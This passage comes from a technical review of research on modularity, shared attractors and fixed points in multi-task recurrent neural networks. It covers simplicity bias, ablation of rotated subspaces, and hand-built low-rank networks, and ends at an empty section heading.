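- Fixed points: the pulses have size 1 or 3, and the output must hold the size of the last one.
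- Limit cycles: the pulses are the same, but the output must oscillate around that size, with an amplitude of 0.5 and a period of 20 steps.
- Line attractor: the pulses can have any size from 1 to 3, and the output must hold the last one.
- Plane attractor: the pulses again range from 1 to 3, and the output must hold the sum of the last two.

The last task requires two stored numbers, because the network will need the latest pulse again when the next one arrives.

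These networks receive no rule input, so only the channel that carries the pulse distinguishes one task from another. During the gaps, the input is zero in every task, so each network has a single set of fixed points for all its tasks. A rule input that stays on, as in the fifteen-task networks, can give each task a different set.

### Three training regimes

Separate outputs raise a question that a shared output doesn't: what should the idle task's output do? Turner and Barak tried three answers.

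| Regime | Tasks in one trial | What the training error counts | Stable states for two one-bit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | One | The active task's output only | 2 |
| Orthogonal | One | Both outputs; the idle one must be 0 | 4 |
| Parallel | Both, at random times | Both outputs | 4 |

The last column gives the smallest solution when each task is to remember whether its last pulse was +1 or −1. In the gated regime, the one-unit memory described earlier could do both tasks. Its state stays at +0.96 or −0.96, a pulse on either input can switch it between the two, and both outputs can depend on it. During task A, output B will also carry A's bit, but the training error does not include output B during that task.

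The same unit doesn't work in the orthogonal regime. During task A, output B must be 0 whether the unit is at +0.96 or −0.96, so output B's weight on the unit must be 0. But then the unit can't drive output B during task B. The network needs a second direction, with task A's states at (±1, 0) and task B's at (0, ±1). In the parallel regime, the network must store both bits at once, so it needs a state for each of the four combinations, (±1, ±1).

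### What the networks learned

Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on each pair of tasks in the gated and orthogonal regimes, and tested the parallel regime on some pairs. They collected the states each network settled into and trained a linear classifier to identify which task a state came from.

In the gated regime, the classifier failed in nearly all networks. Tasks that needed the same kind of attractor overlapped completely. Tasks that needed different kinds still used the same region of state space, even when one required fixed points and the other limit cycles. A single structure can serve both tasks. For example, suppose the state moves around one of two circles, at heights 1 and 3. An output that depends only on the height stays constant, while an output that reads the height plus one coordinate of the circular motion oscillates.

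In the orthogonal regime, the attractors of the two tasks separated. This result is less informative than the gated one, because the orthogonal regime nearly guarantees separation. With these pulses, an active output always has a target of at least 0.5, and an idle output has a target of 0. Output B is therefore a linear classifier for the two tasks, and any network that performs them well will pass the test. The gated result shows whether a network separates the attractors when the outputs do not require it.

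Turner and Barak also divided the variance between the two tasks' states by the variance within each task. If both tasks use the states −1 and +1 on some axis, the ratio is 0. If the second task uses 3 and 5 instead, the combined variance rises from 1 to 5 while the variance within each task stays at 1, so the ratio is 4. The ratio was low in the gated regime and much higher in the orthogonal one. But two line attractors that cross at their midpoints would also give a ratio of 0, and a linear classifier couldn't separate them either.

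A third measure is the number of eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix with magnitude above 1, which indicates how many directions are unstable around the zero state, at least in a network without bias terms. For every pair of tasks, this number was higher in the orthogonal regime. Turner and Barak then trained networks on two to six one-bit tasks. In the orthogonal and parallel regimes, the number of unstable directions grew in proportion to the number of tasks, but in the gated regime it stayed at one, whereas two crossing lines would have needed two. Gated recurrent units, a more complex architecture, gave similar results.

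They call this tendency the simplicity bias: a network develops the simplest set of attractors that is enough for all its tasks.

### A bias, not a constraint

The gated networks shared an attractor even though the gated regime also allows separate ones. When Turner and Barak took networks that had learned separate attractors in the orthogonal regime and continued training them in the gated regime, with added noise, the attractors stayed separate.

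Separate attractors therefore also meet the requirements of the gated regime, and training does not merge them once they exist. The control is weaker evidence about how strongly training prefers the shared solution, because a network from the orthogonal regime already produces the right active output. Its training error is low from the start, so there is little gradient to change it. The control does show that the outcome depends on the network's training history as well as its current tasks.

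### How one attractor captures a second task

Turner and Barak explain the bias by the order in which attractors appear during training. At first, the only stable state is near zero, and the network retains no memory of any pulse. Training strengthens the recurrent weights until a stable state appears elsewhere. From then on, pulses from either task drive the network to that state.

In the one-unit memory, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b), an attractor can erase almost all trace of which task a pulse came from. If the unit starts at 0 and a pulse raises b for one step, by 0.5 in task A and by 1.5 in task B, the unit is at 0.46 in task A and 0.91 in task B after one step. After five steps, it is at 0.956 and 0.957. If both tasks' outputs can be produced correctly from that state, the error falls for both tasks and training puts no pressure on the network to form a second attractor.

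To watch this happen, they used networks whose recurrent weight matrix has rank two:

W_rec = m nᵀ

Here m and n each have one row per unit and two columns. The recurrent input to the units is m(nᵀh), so between pulses the network's future depends on its state h only through the two numbers in nᵀh. One can therefore map all of the dynamics on a plane by computing the speed at every point of a grid, without relying on a search that might miss fixed points.

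In the parallel regime with two one-bit tasks, the zero state was the only stable state at the start of training. When one eigenvalue of the weight matrix passed 1, the zero state became unstable and two stable states appeared. Later a second eigenvalue passed 1, and soon afterwards there were four stable states, one for each combination of bits. The error dropped each time. The orthogonal regime also went through two such steps, but the gated regime needed only one.

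When a task does demand another attractor, Turner and Barak expect it to form near the existing one, because of how gradient descent changes the weights. If the network is in state h and the error signal for the units is a, one training step changes the recurrent weights by −η a hᵀ, where η is the step size. In some other state h′, this changes the units' input by

−η a (h · h′)

The change is large if h′ points in a similar direction to h and zero if the two are perpendicular. Learning in one state therefore mostly changes the network's behaviour in similar states.

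*KPFlow* extends the same idea into a general explanation of why trained networks have simple dynamics. It describes 500 tanh networks trained on MemoryPro, with initial recurrent weights ranging from very weak to strong enough to make the activity chaotic. Training typically produced a ring of fixed points at every strength. Even with the strongest initial weights, the part of the gradient that comes from adjusting weights acted in only about seven dimensions. This part depends on overlaps like h · h′, and the activity and inputs span few directions. The account supports Turner and Barak's explanation, but it concerns how many directions training can use and doesn't by itself predict that two tasks will share an attractor.

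### Positions on a shared line

Tasks can share an attractor but use it differently. Turner and Barak trained rank-two networks on six tasks at once, each requiring a different function of the last pulse as output. With the pulse rescaled to a number v between 0 and 1, the functions were v, v², v⁴, 1 − v, (1 − v)² and (1 − v)⁴. All six tasks used one line attractor, but the spacing of states along it differed between tasks.

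The spacing depended mainly on how steep the function was at each v, and much less on its values, because the output is a linear readout. If x is the position on the line and the line is roughly straight, the output is cx + d for some constants c and d. Tasks that output v² and 1 − v² can therefore use the same positions, with the sign of c reversed. For the pulses 0, 0.5 and 1, both tasks need positions in the proportions 0, 0.25 and 1. The function (1 − v)² needs 1, 0.25 and 0 for the same pulses, or 0, 0.75 and 1 with the sign of c reversed, so either the middle pulse must be elsewhere or the order of the states must be reversed. The link with steepness was stronger in full-rank networks that learned only two of the functions.

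### Do the two studies disagree?

Turner and Barak conclude that modules may not form in recurrent networks without specific incentives, and that modularity in a network indicates some constraint on its architecture. Driscoll and colleagues found modules in networks they had trained without any pressure intended to produce them.

The disagreement is partly about what "module" means. Turner and Barak look for a separate structure for each task, while Driscoll and colleagues look for one for each computation, which several tasks may use. Two tasks that store a number on the same line attractor are therefore evidence against modularity under the first definition, but a clear example of a shared motif under the second. Both studies found that networks reuse attractors, and neither found that they build a separate one for each task.

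The fifteen-task network still differs from Turner and Barak's gated networks. It used different attractors to remember categories and angles, and lesions could disrupt either memory without disrupting the other. Following the simplicity bias, it could have stored the category as a position on the ring it already had. The gated networks merged tasks that seem less alike than these two memory tasks.

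One candidate explanation is the shared output. As Turner and Barak point out, if two tasks use the same output but require different values, the network must be in different states. The fifteen tasks make many such demands, so one can check whether separate attractors appear where the demands conflict:

| Pair of tasks | Do they need different outputs at that time? | Attractors or other fixed points |
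|---|---|---|
| DelayAnti and ReactPro, stimulus | Yes: silence in one, a response in the other | Separate |
| The two category tasks, first stimulus | No: silence in both | Shared |
| MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, response | Yes: opposite directions for the same stimulus | Shared |
| Category memory and angle memory | No: silence in both | Separate |

The first two rows fit the explanation. DelayAnti and ReactPro closely resemble a pair in the orthogonal regime, where an output must be zero in one task and active in the other. The last two rows do not fit. MemoryPro and MemoryAnti require opposite responses, but the network satisfies both by going to opposite positions on one ring. Opposite responses require different states, but not necessarily different attractors. The two kinds of memory are also separate, although neither allows any output during the delay.

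A small experiment by Turner and Barak supports this. They trained networks on v² and (1 − v)² with six arrangements of inputs and outputs. With separate outputs, a network could use similar states for the same pulse in both tasks. With a shared output, it had to align its states by output value instead, much as position on the MemoryPro ring corresponds to the response rather than the stimulus. The shared output changed how the tasks were arranged, but that alone does not give them separate modules.

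Conflicting outputs therefore explain some of the separation in the fifteen-task networks, though probably not the most interesting part. The rule input seems a better explanation for the rest. Because it stays on throughout the trial, it can silence units and change the fixed points from task to task, so an attractor that formed for one task need not capture the others. Turner and Barak left out such a signal because it would put the tasks' attractors in different dynamical systems. The penalty on activity may also contribute, since it favours separate units when activity can't be negative. Driscoll and colleagues attribute the separation to the structure of their tasks. Training the fifteen tasks with separate outputs, or without a constant rule input, would test these explanations directly, but nobody has done so yet.

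Tanh units are a less likely cause. Saha and colleagues showed that modules in tanh networks can be invisible in single units, but Turner and Barak's classifier used the whole state, so it didn't depend on modules lining up with units.

### Separate channels can also prevent sharing

Separate channels don't always lead to a shared solution. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) looked at weights and found almost the opposite. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that kept as few weights as possible while preserving one of the network's functions. The weights the mask kept are the module for that function.

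In one experiment, a network had to add two pairs of numbers (modulo 100), with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The two additions shared few weights, even though the operation was identical and one set of weights could in principle have done both. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates, removing the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair to 2% but left accuracy on the second at 99% or higher. Presenting one pair at a time, which resembles the gated regime, made no real difference.

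When addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights near the input and output and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are similar.

The two findings are compatible if attractors cause sharing. Turner and Barak's tasks force the network to hold a value after the input ends, so the state settles and loses information about where the pulse came from. The addition task has no such delay, so the two computations don't have to converge. The studies also measure different things, and two computations could reach the same region of state space through different weights. Turner and Barak's result is therefore best read as a claim about memory and other lasting activity, not about every computation in a recurrent network.

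A recent feedforward example fits their claim that modules need an incentive. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026), a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units learned five rules for calculating with binary sequences. The rules shared inputs but had separate outputs. When training favoured sparse weights, groups of weights came to serve particular rules. Weights in early layers tended to support several rules, and those in deeper layers tended to support fewer or only one. The network has no recurrent connections, so the result can't show how sparsity would affect shared attractors.

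### The same fixed points in thousands of networks

Turner and Barak's argument assumes that training leads to attractors. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested how far this depends on the network's design. They combined four architectures (one ordinary and three gated), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained 30 networks with each combination. This gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks: three-bit memory, sine waves and context-dependent integration.

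They compared the networks' geometry by measuring how well a linear transformation could match one network's activity to another's. They also compared the networks' fixed points. For the three-bit memory, they started each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. This gave a table of the probabilities of moving from one fixed point to another, which doesn't depend on the distances or angles between them.

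The networks' geometry differed according to their architecture and activation function. Comparing geometry could mislead, since a trained network was sometimes more similar to an untrained one than to a trained network with a different activation function. The networks' fixed points were much more alike. In the three-bit memory and sine wave tasks, the fixed points had much the same arrangements that Sussillo and Barak had found, and in the integration task, networks of every architecture developed approximate line attractors.

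The agreement has limits. In the integration task, the arrangement of fixed points along the line still differed between activation functions. Ordinary networks stored the total along a single direction, with one eigenvalue near 1, whereas gated networks had many such eigenvalues and spread the total over several directions. The comparison also requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the fewer than 10% of networks that didn't have the usual number, which removed the clearest exceptions.

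Later work found more variation. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, including the N-bit version of the memory task. For each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next state from recent ones, then compared these rules between networks, allowing for rotations. As they added channels to a task, the dynamics of separately trained networks became more similar, but their weights became more different. Lengthening the memory delay in a task that required comparing two pulses had the same two effects. Larger networks were more alike in both dynamics and weights.

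This helps explain why a harder set of tasks might produce consistent motifs, since fewer kinds of dynamics will work when a network has more to do. It also shows that similar dynamics don't imply similar weights, which is a reason to treat shared weights and shared attractors as separate kinds of evidence.

### Solving the same tasks without them

Thousands of networks can reach the same solution because the task allows no other or because ordinary training always finds that one. Qian and Pehlevan distinguished between these explanations with their penalty for resembling an ordinary network. They then repeated the procedure, and the second alternative network had to differ from both the ordinary network and the first alternative.

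On the three-bit memory, the first alternative had no stable fixed point at any of the eight outputs, and its state circled around unstable points instead. The second alternative had a fixed point at each output, but none of them attracted the state. On MemoryPro, all the ordinary networks developed the familiar ring. The first alternative had a line of unstable fixed points, and its activity rotated throughout the memory period, as did the direction in state space that encoded the remembered angle.

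A network can hold a memory while its activity keeps changing. Suppose two oscillations both advance by 10 degrees per step, and the stimulus sets the first one 60 degrees ahead of the second. After seven steps, they are at 130 and 70 degrees, and after 20 steps, they are at 260 and 200. The difference is always 60 degrees. A fixed-point search would find at most an unstable point at the centre of the oscillations and would miss the memory. Qian and Pehlevan note that their networks resemble a theory of this kind, though they don't establish that the networks use this exact scheme.

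The alternatives might have been ordinary solutions in a form that was hard to recognize, so the researchers also tested all the networks under unfamiliar conditions. Under the training conditions, the ordinary networks usually did better, and the alternatives made small but visible errors on the three-bit task. But in MemoryPro, the first alternative clearly outperformed the ordinary networks when noise was high and the memory period took up most of the trial, and did clearly worse when the memory period was short. This pattern would be unlikely if the first alternative were just the ring in another form.

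The way researchers train the networks therefore explains much of why fixed-point attractors appear regularly, though the evidence comes from a few alternative networks, each trained on one task. Qian and Pehlevan leave multi-task networks to future work, and the results of Huang and colleagues give some reason to expect fewer alternatives in them.

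## Modules hidden across units: tanh networks and rotated subspaces

Lesioning clusters of units can reveal a module only if the module corresponds to particular units. Suppose a network has two units and performs two tasks. In task A its state is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on the answer, and in task B it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each unit takes the values 1 and −1 equally often in both tasks, so both units have a fractional task variance of 0.

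The output for task A can read (h₁ + h₂)/2, and the output for task B can read (h₁ − h₂)/2. Silencing unit 2 halves both outputs. It also makes the two tasks harder to tell apart, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) both become (1, 0). Removing the direction (1, 1), by subtracting the part of the state that lies along it, sends both of task A's states to (0, 0) and leaves task B's states unchanged. Removing (1, −1) does the reverse. The network therefore has two perfectly separable modules that cannot be separated by lesioning single units.

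The tanh networks in which Yang and colleagues found hardly any clusters could be like this.

### Traces in the variance matrix

Driscoll and colleagues suggested that tanh networks do contain clusters, but that these don't line up with units, so a method that sorts units can't find them. Their evidence is that, in the comparison of 48 settings, task periods were related in much the same way in tanh networks as in the other networks.

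A matrix of unit variances can reveal modules that aren't aligned with units, because an arbitrary direction in a network with hundreds of units usually involves some units more than others. Two task periods that use the same directions therefore have similar rows in the matrix, even if no unit is specialised. The method fails only when the directions involve all units equally, as in the two-unit example, where the two tasks have identical rows.

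Fixed points provide evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the axes changes the fixed points' coordinates but not their number or eigenvalues. Driscoll and colleagues also show examples of shared category memories and shared continuous memories in networks with different activation functions. Neither kind of evidence establishes that one can disrupt a component of a tanh network and spare the rest.

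### Searching for the right directions

Saha and colleagues tested this by ablation. They looked for a matrix Q that gives each task its own block of coordinates and puts everything else in a residual block. Q can reorder the units, rotate the state or apply a more general linear map.

The general map matters when two tasks use directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose task A varies along (1, 0) and task B along (0.6, 0.8). Under a rotation, deleting task A means removing the direction (1, 0), which also shrinks task B's signal from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). With a general map, we can instead write the state as a(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8) and set a to zero, which leaves task B's signal unchanged.

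However, the map stretches some directions more than others. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, is 2 in this example but would exceed 100 if the two directions were one degree apart. When the condition number is high, small disturbances can have large effects on the new coordinates, so the method penalises high values.

To find Q, the researchers recorded states from the intact network and trained Q together with two linear readouts. One readout had to produce the correct output for task A from block A alone, and the other had to do the same for task B from block B. The researchers initialized Q using the units' fractional task variances, placing the units most specific to each task in that task's block. They initialized the general map with the best rotation they had found.

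This training makes each block sufficient for its own task, but block A may still contain information about task B, and the network may not need either block. The researchers therefore ran the network on new trials and removed one block at every time step, because removing it only once would let the recurrent connections restore the signal from the rest of the state.

### The double-dissociation index

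They summarise the result in one number:

DDI = max( min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0 )

S_A is the drop in accuracy on task A after removing block A, and C_A is the collateral drop on task B. S_B and C_B are the corresponding drops for block B.

For example, suppose the intact network is 95% correct on both tasks. Removing block A lowers accuracy to 35% on task A and 90% on task B, so S_A is 0.60 and C_A is 0.05. Removing block B lowers accuracy to 45% on task B and 85% on task A, so S_B is 0.50 and C_B is 0.10. The index is the smaller intended effect minus the larger side effect, or 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40, so one highly selective lesion can't produce a high score on its own.

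An index of zero means that the worst side effect was at least as large as the weaker intended effect, so the lesions may still have had an effect.

### Anti against DM 1

Saha and colleagues trained ordinary, ungated networks of 256 softplus or tanh units on eleven of the twenty tasks, and both types exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. The tanh units were much less specialised than the softplus units, at least for Anti and DM 1. This removes one doubt about the 2019 result, which was that gating might explain the difference, since every successful tanh network in that study was gated.

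The table gives the index for that pair.

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reordering of units found by training | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing the units that seemed most specific to one task impaired other tasks so much that the index was zero. Rotating the same states gave a clear double dissociation, and a general map did somewhat better. The softplus networks separated at every level, but a rotation still improved on single units, so their modules don't line up perfectly with units either.

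The softplus column gives 0.70 for the linear map and 0.73 for the rotation, but the best linear map must do at least as well as the best rotation, because every rotation is also a permitted linear map. The difference could be sampling error, since each accuracy comes from 500 trials and is uncertain by up to about two percentage points. The training also optimises the readouts rather than the index, so it may not find the map with the highest index. For the same reason, the 0.08 for reordered tanh units comes from one search, and a better grouping may exist.

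### Could the map create the separation?

A flexible map with 65,536 entries might separate two tasks in almost any network. The researchers also saved the map at intervals during training and kept the version that did best on a proxy for the index. The values of 0.70 and 0.47 for general maps are the highest across all the block sizes and condition-number limits they tried, so they are somewhat optimistic.

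Saha and colleagues ran two of their controls on ten tanh networks trained on Mante and colleagues' task, in which the network must judge either motion or colour. The learned maps had an average index of 0.26 in this comparison. For each network, they also tried 100 random maps that stretched the state by the same amounts as the learned map but in random directions, and these averaged 0.0009. When they trained new maps after shuffling the correct answers, the index averaged 0.01.

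The random maps show that stretching alone does not produce a dissociation, but they are a weak control. A block of 15 random directions out of 256 captures only about 6% of a typical signal, so removing it should do little harm. Shuffling the answers is a better control because the map is trained in the same way, although shuffling leaves no real structure for the map to find.

The most useful control applies the method to real pairs of tasks that share a computation. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for DM 1 against Dly DM 1 or Ctx DM 1 was at most 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. The method therefore doesn't separate every pair of tasks it is given.

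These pairs were always likely to fail, however, because damaging the comparison in DM 1 also damages a task that contains the same comparison. A harder test would use tasks that have different requirements but still share an attractor, such as those in Turner and Barak's gated networks. The method should find no double dissociation between them.

The positive result for the eleven-task networks is also narrow. The researchers tested three of the 55 possible task pairs, and only Anti and DM 1 separated. They chose it as a pair with no computation in common, which is the kind most likely to separate. The result shows that a tanh network can contain separable parts that unit lesions miss, but not how much of the network is organised this way.

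The index of 0.47 indicates only partial separation, although correct guesses keep its highest possible value slightly below 1. Under the scoring rule used, a network that responds in random directions is right on 20% of trials, and one that picks randomly between the two stimuli in DM 1 is right on about half. Guessing therefore explains some of the gap between 0.47 and 1, but the softplus networks reached 0.70 under the same limit.

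Removing a block also has side effects. Setting coordinates to zero removes their average value along with the signal. In a softplus network, it can also create states the network could never reach. For example, removing the direction (1, 1) from the state (2, 0) gives (1, −1), but softplus units cannot be negative. Replacing the coordinates with their average would reduce this problem.

### Motion and colour

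On Mante and colleagues' task, neither single units nor rotations gave an index much above zero at any block size. But with the general map, the index rose with block size up to about 15 or 20 dimensions per block, then levelled off at about 0.28. The directions that serve motion and colour in these networks are apparently separable but not perpendicular.

| Part removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
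|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Residual block | 72% | 72% |

The index of 0.28 is roughly three-quarters of the maximum possible here, though it is lower than the 0.47 for Anti and DM 1. Each answer is one of two, so guessing gives 50% and accuracy can fall by only about 37 points. Without the motion block, the network does little better than guessing about motion but judges colour nearly as well as before.

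Removing the residual block harms both tasks equally, so both must depend on information that isn't specific to either. The final choice between two responses is an obvious candidate, since both contexts require it, but the researchers did not identify what the residual contains and left its organisation as an open question.

They also compared their blocks with the method Mante and colleagues had used on their recordings, which uses regression to find the single direction that best predicts a variable. The directions it found explained 77% of the variance in motion strength and 76% in colour strength, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network evidently carries enough of the information in other directions to respond correctly without it. A direction, like a selective unit, can therefore track a variable without being necessary for the task.

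### Where a computation lives and how it runs

Saha and colleagues found these subspaces, and similar ones in image and language models, without looking for fixed points. Their method identifies the directions a task depends on, but not the dynamics along them. A block might contain a ring of fixed points, or it might only pass on a stimulus that is still present. Removing the block would ruin performance on the task in either case.

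Fixed-point analysis and ablation can divide the same network differently. Suppose the units in the two-unit example are unconnected copies of the one-unit memory described earlier. The network then has four stable states, (±0.96, ±0.96), which are the states that tasks A and B use, apart from a small change of scale. The fixed points form a grid aligned with the units, which suggests one module per unit. Ablation suggests one module per diagonal, because removing the (1, 1) direction at every step deletes task A and leaves task B's two states in place. Both descriptions are correct, because the units evolve independently but each task depends on one diagonal.

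The index is also designed to find modules that belong to a single task. In the two-task network of Driscoll and colleagues, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti share a ring, which is a module in their terms. Removing the ring would harm both tasks, so a pair like this would probably score close to zero. Finding such shared modules in tanh networks would require blocks that correspond to computations, such as storing an angle or reversing it. One could then remove a block and search for fixed points again, as Driscoll and colleagues did after lesioning clusters of softplus units. Saha and colleagues have so far divided networks between only two functions at a time.

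### Why non-negative units line up with variables

A subspace can serve a task in any orientation, so it is surprising that softplus networks tend to align their subspaces with single units. The usual training penalty on squared weights doesn't explain this alignment. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, the penalty is lowest when different variables occupy perpendicular directions. The diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, as are the unit axes, so the penalty is the same for both arrangements.

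The preference comes from the penalty on the constant baseline that keeps a unit's activity from going negative. Whittington and colleagues had already shown in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that this penalty favours separate units for independent variables.

The two-unit example shows when this matters. Let the signals for A and B each be +1 or −1. In the diagonal arrangement, they run along (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the aligned arrangement, each signal has its own unit and is scaled to be as strong as in the diagonal arrangement. If activity can't be negative, every unit also gets the smallest constant baseline that keeps it at zero or above. The table gives the average squared activity, summed over both units.

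| Units and signals | Diagonal | Aligned with units |
|---|---|---|
| Activity can be negative, both signals present | 4 | 4 |
| No negative activity, both signals present | 12 | 8 |
| No negative activity, one signal at a time | 4 | 6 |

The first row describes a tanh network. Rotating the states doesn't change the penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor aligning modules with units. In the second row, a diagonal unit needs a baseline of 2 because both signals can be at their lowest value together, and the aligned arrangement has the lower penalty. In the third row, the signals never reach their extremes together, and the diagonal arrangement has the lower penalty even though activity still can't be negative.

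### Range instead of independence

Dorrell and colleagues turned this comparison into an exact test for linear networks. For two variables, the test compares two shapes. The first is the smallest convex shape that contains every combination of values that occurs, with each combination plotted as a point. If the variables are uncorrelated and each averages zero, the second is an ellipse whose half-width along each axis is the distance from zero to that variable's nearer extreme. The most efficient network gives each variable its own units exactly when the convex shape contains the ellipse.

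For variables that run from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. If all combinations occur, the shape is a square, which contains the circle. If only one variable is active at a time, the shape is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), which does not contain the circle. Cutting off one corner of the square favors mixing once the cut enters the circle, which happens when the sum of the variables never falls below about −1.41. Whether mixing is favored can therefore depend on a single data point at a corner.

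The test also covers correlated variables, with a suitable correction to the ellipse. Suppose two variables take the values +1 and −1 and agree on 90% of trials. They are far from independent, but all four combinations occur, so separate units are still optimal.

The researchers tested the same idea in recurrent networks by training linear networks to produce two oscillations. The networks mixed the oscillations in the same units when one frequency was an exact multiple of the other. This is because cos t and cos 2t are never both −1. A unit that carries cos t + 0.2 cos 2t never falls below −0.8, so it needs a smaller baseline than a unit that carries cos t alone. When the ratio of the frequencies was irrational, the networks kept the oscillations in separate units, because the oscillations then come arbitrarily close to every combination of values.

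In a further experiment, closer to the multi-task networks, the researchers trained ReLU networks to reproduce the activity of random tanh networks, with penalties on activity and weights. The ReLU units remained specialised when the inputs made the variables correlated but still let them reach their extremes together, but became mixed when the researchers removed the extreme combinations.

They also trained linear recurrent networks to report an animal's position and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. Separate units represented position and displacement until every room had the reward in one of those two places, and then the representations mixed. The correlation between the two variables rose as the share of these rooms grew, but some combinations of position and displacement became impossible only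 when all the rooms were of this kind.

In practice, rare combinations may not affect whether the variables separate. With four corner points, one of which occurred 1% of the time, the variables separated if the network had to reproduce every point accurately. With a smaller penalty for errors, the optimal solution mixed the variables and had a large error at the rare point.

Dorrell and colleagues prove a weaker result for angles, which most of the multi-task studies use. Two angles that can occur in every combination should have separate groups of units. But within a group, the sine and cosine of an angle don't need separate units, because they can't both be −1. Units that each prefer a different direction are just as efficient.

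The theory doesn't fully explain specialisation for separate tasks such as Anti and DM 1, which correspond to the table's third row. Even if the rule input silences the idle unit, the cost of the aligned arrangement only falls from 6 to 4, which equals the cost of the diagonal one. Something else must favour specialised units, perhaps the need to keep motifs from interfering with each other, which Driscoll and colleagues emphasise.

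The type of weight penalty could matter too. Unlike the sum of squared weights, the sum of their absolute values changes when the weight vector is rotated. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1.41, 0) have the same sum of squares, but their absolute values sum to 2 and 1.41. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, feedforward ReLU networks trained with the absolute-value penalty had smaller and more specialised groups of weights than those trained with the squared penalty. The absolute-value penalty might therefore push the modules of a tanh network to align with individual units, where ordinary lesions could find them.

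## A network built by hand: many tasks stored in the same units

Most of the networks described so far were trained, so it is hard to tell which of their features the tasks require. In *A theory of multi-task computation and task selection*, Marschall, Clark and Litwin-Kumar (2026) chose the weights directly. They stored many tasks in the same units and gave each task its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to all the others, but the tasks still interfere with each other.

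A "task" in this model is only a pattern of dynamics, such as a rhythm or a memory with two stable states. It has no stimulus or response, so it is closer to one of Driscoll and colleagues' motifs than to a task like MemoryPro.

### Low-rank weights

The simplest building block is a weight matrix of rank one, in which the weight from unit j to unit i is the product m_i n_j. Take three units with m = (2, 1, −1) and n = (1, 0.5, 0). If their activities are (0.2, 0.4, 0.9), their sum weighted by n is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. The recurrent input to the units is then 0.4 times m, or (0.8, 0.4, −0.4). The activities (0.4, 0, 0.1) also have a weighted sum of 0.4, so they produce the same input.

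The recurrent input depends only on this one number, called a latent variable, just as it depended on two numbers in Turner and Barak's rank-two networks. The overlap between the two lists, here 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, determines whether the feedback sustains itself. A small change in the activities along m produces feedback 2.5 times as large.

A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such products and gives the network R latent variables. Real networks rarely have exactly this structure, but the idea still holds when some connections are missing. In *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, Herbert and Ostojic (2022) deleted connections at random, which formally gives the matrix full rank, but a few eigenvalues still stood apart from the rest.

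Marschall and colleagues give each task a rank-two piece, multiply it by a strength D, and add up the pieces. They draw the entries of m and n from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The entries are independent between tasks but correlated within each task, and these correlations create the task's dynamics. Every unit therefore takes part in every task, and no group of units specialises in any of them. The tasks' subspaces are nearly perpendicular because random directions in a large space usually are. With 8,000 units, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.01.

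### Two tasks and one gain

The units have an S-shaped activation function that has a slope of 1 at zero and flattens towards −1 and 1. The average slope over all units is the network's gain, G. It determines how strongly the network responds to its own feedback, and it falls as the units become more active.

For each task, activity in its subspace grows or shrinks at the rate

D · G · a − 1

per time constant of a unit. Here a is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the task's overlaps. D and a differ between tasks, but G is the same for all of them.

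In one simulation, the network stores a rhythm and a two-state memory, both with a = 0.8. Suppose the rhythm has a strength of 2.2 and the memory a strength of 2.

| | Growth rate of the rhythm | Growth rate of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Little activity, gain 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Rhythm at full size, gain 0.57 | 0 | −0.09 |

At first the rhythm and the memory both grow, and the memory moves toward one of its two stable states. But the rhythm keeps growing until the gain has dropped to 1/(2.2 × 0.8) = 0.57. At that gain the memory's two stable fixed points disappear, so its activity decays to zero. When Marschall and colleagues made the memory the stronger task, the rhythm died out instead.

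Tasks in a nonlinear network compete through the units they share, whatever the angle between their subspaces. Even if the network is so large that the subspaces are exactly perpendicular, the tasks don't run independently, as they would in a linear network, where the gain never changes. Removing the rhythm's subspace would bring the memory back, because the gain would rise again.

Marschall and colleagues saw much the same competition with other activation functions, both in units whose activity is never negative and in ReLU units with general inhibition to stop their activity from growing without limit.

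This result depends on the Gaussian weights. A task stays active only if D · G · a equals 1 on average, and two tasks of different strength can't both meet this condition with the same G. Yet Sussillo and Barak's trained network held three bits at once, and Turner and Barak's rank-two networks held two, so their weights must have a structure that a single Gaussian distribution lacks.

The competition can also be slow. At a rate of −0.09, the memory takes about 11 time constants to shrink to 37% of its size. With the 100-millisecond time constant common in the multi-task networks, that is 1.1 seconds, a substantial part of a trial.

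### Many tasks at once

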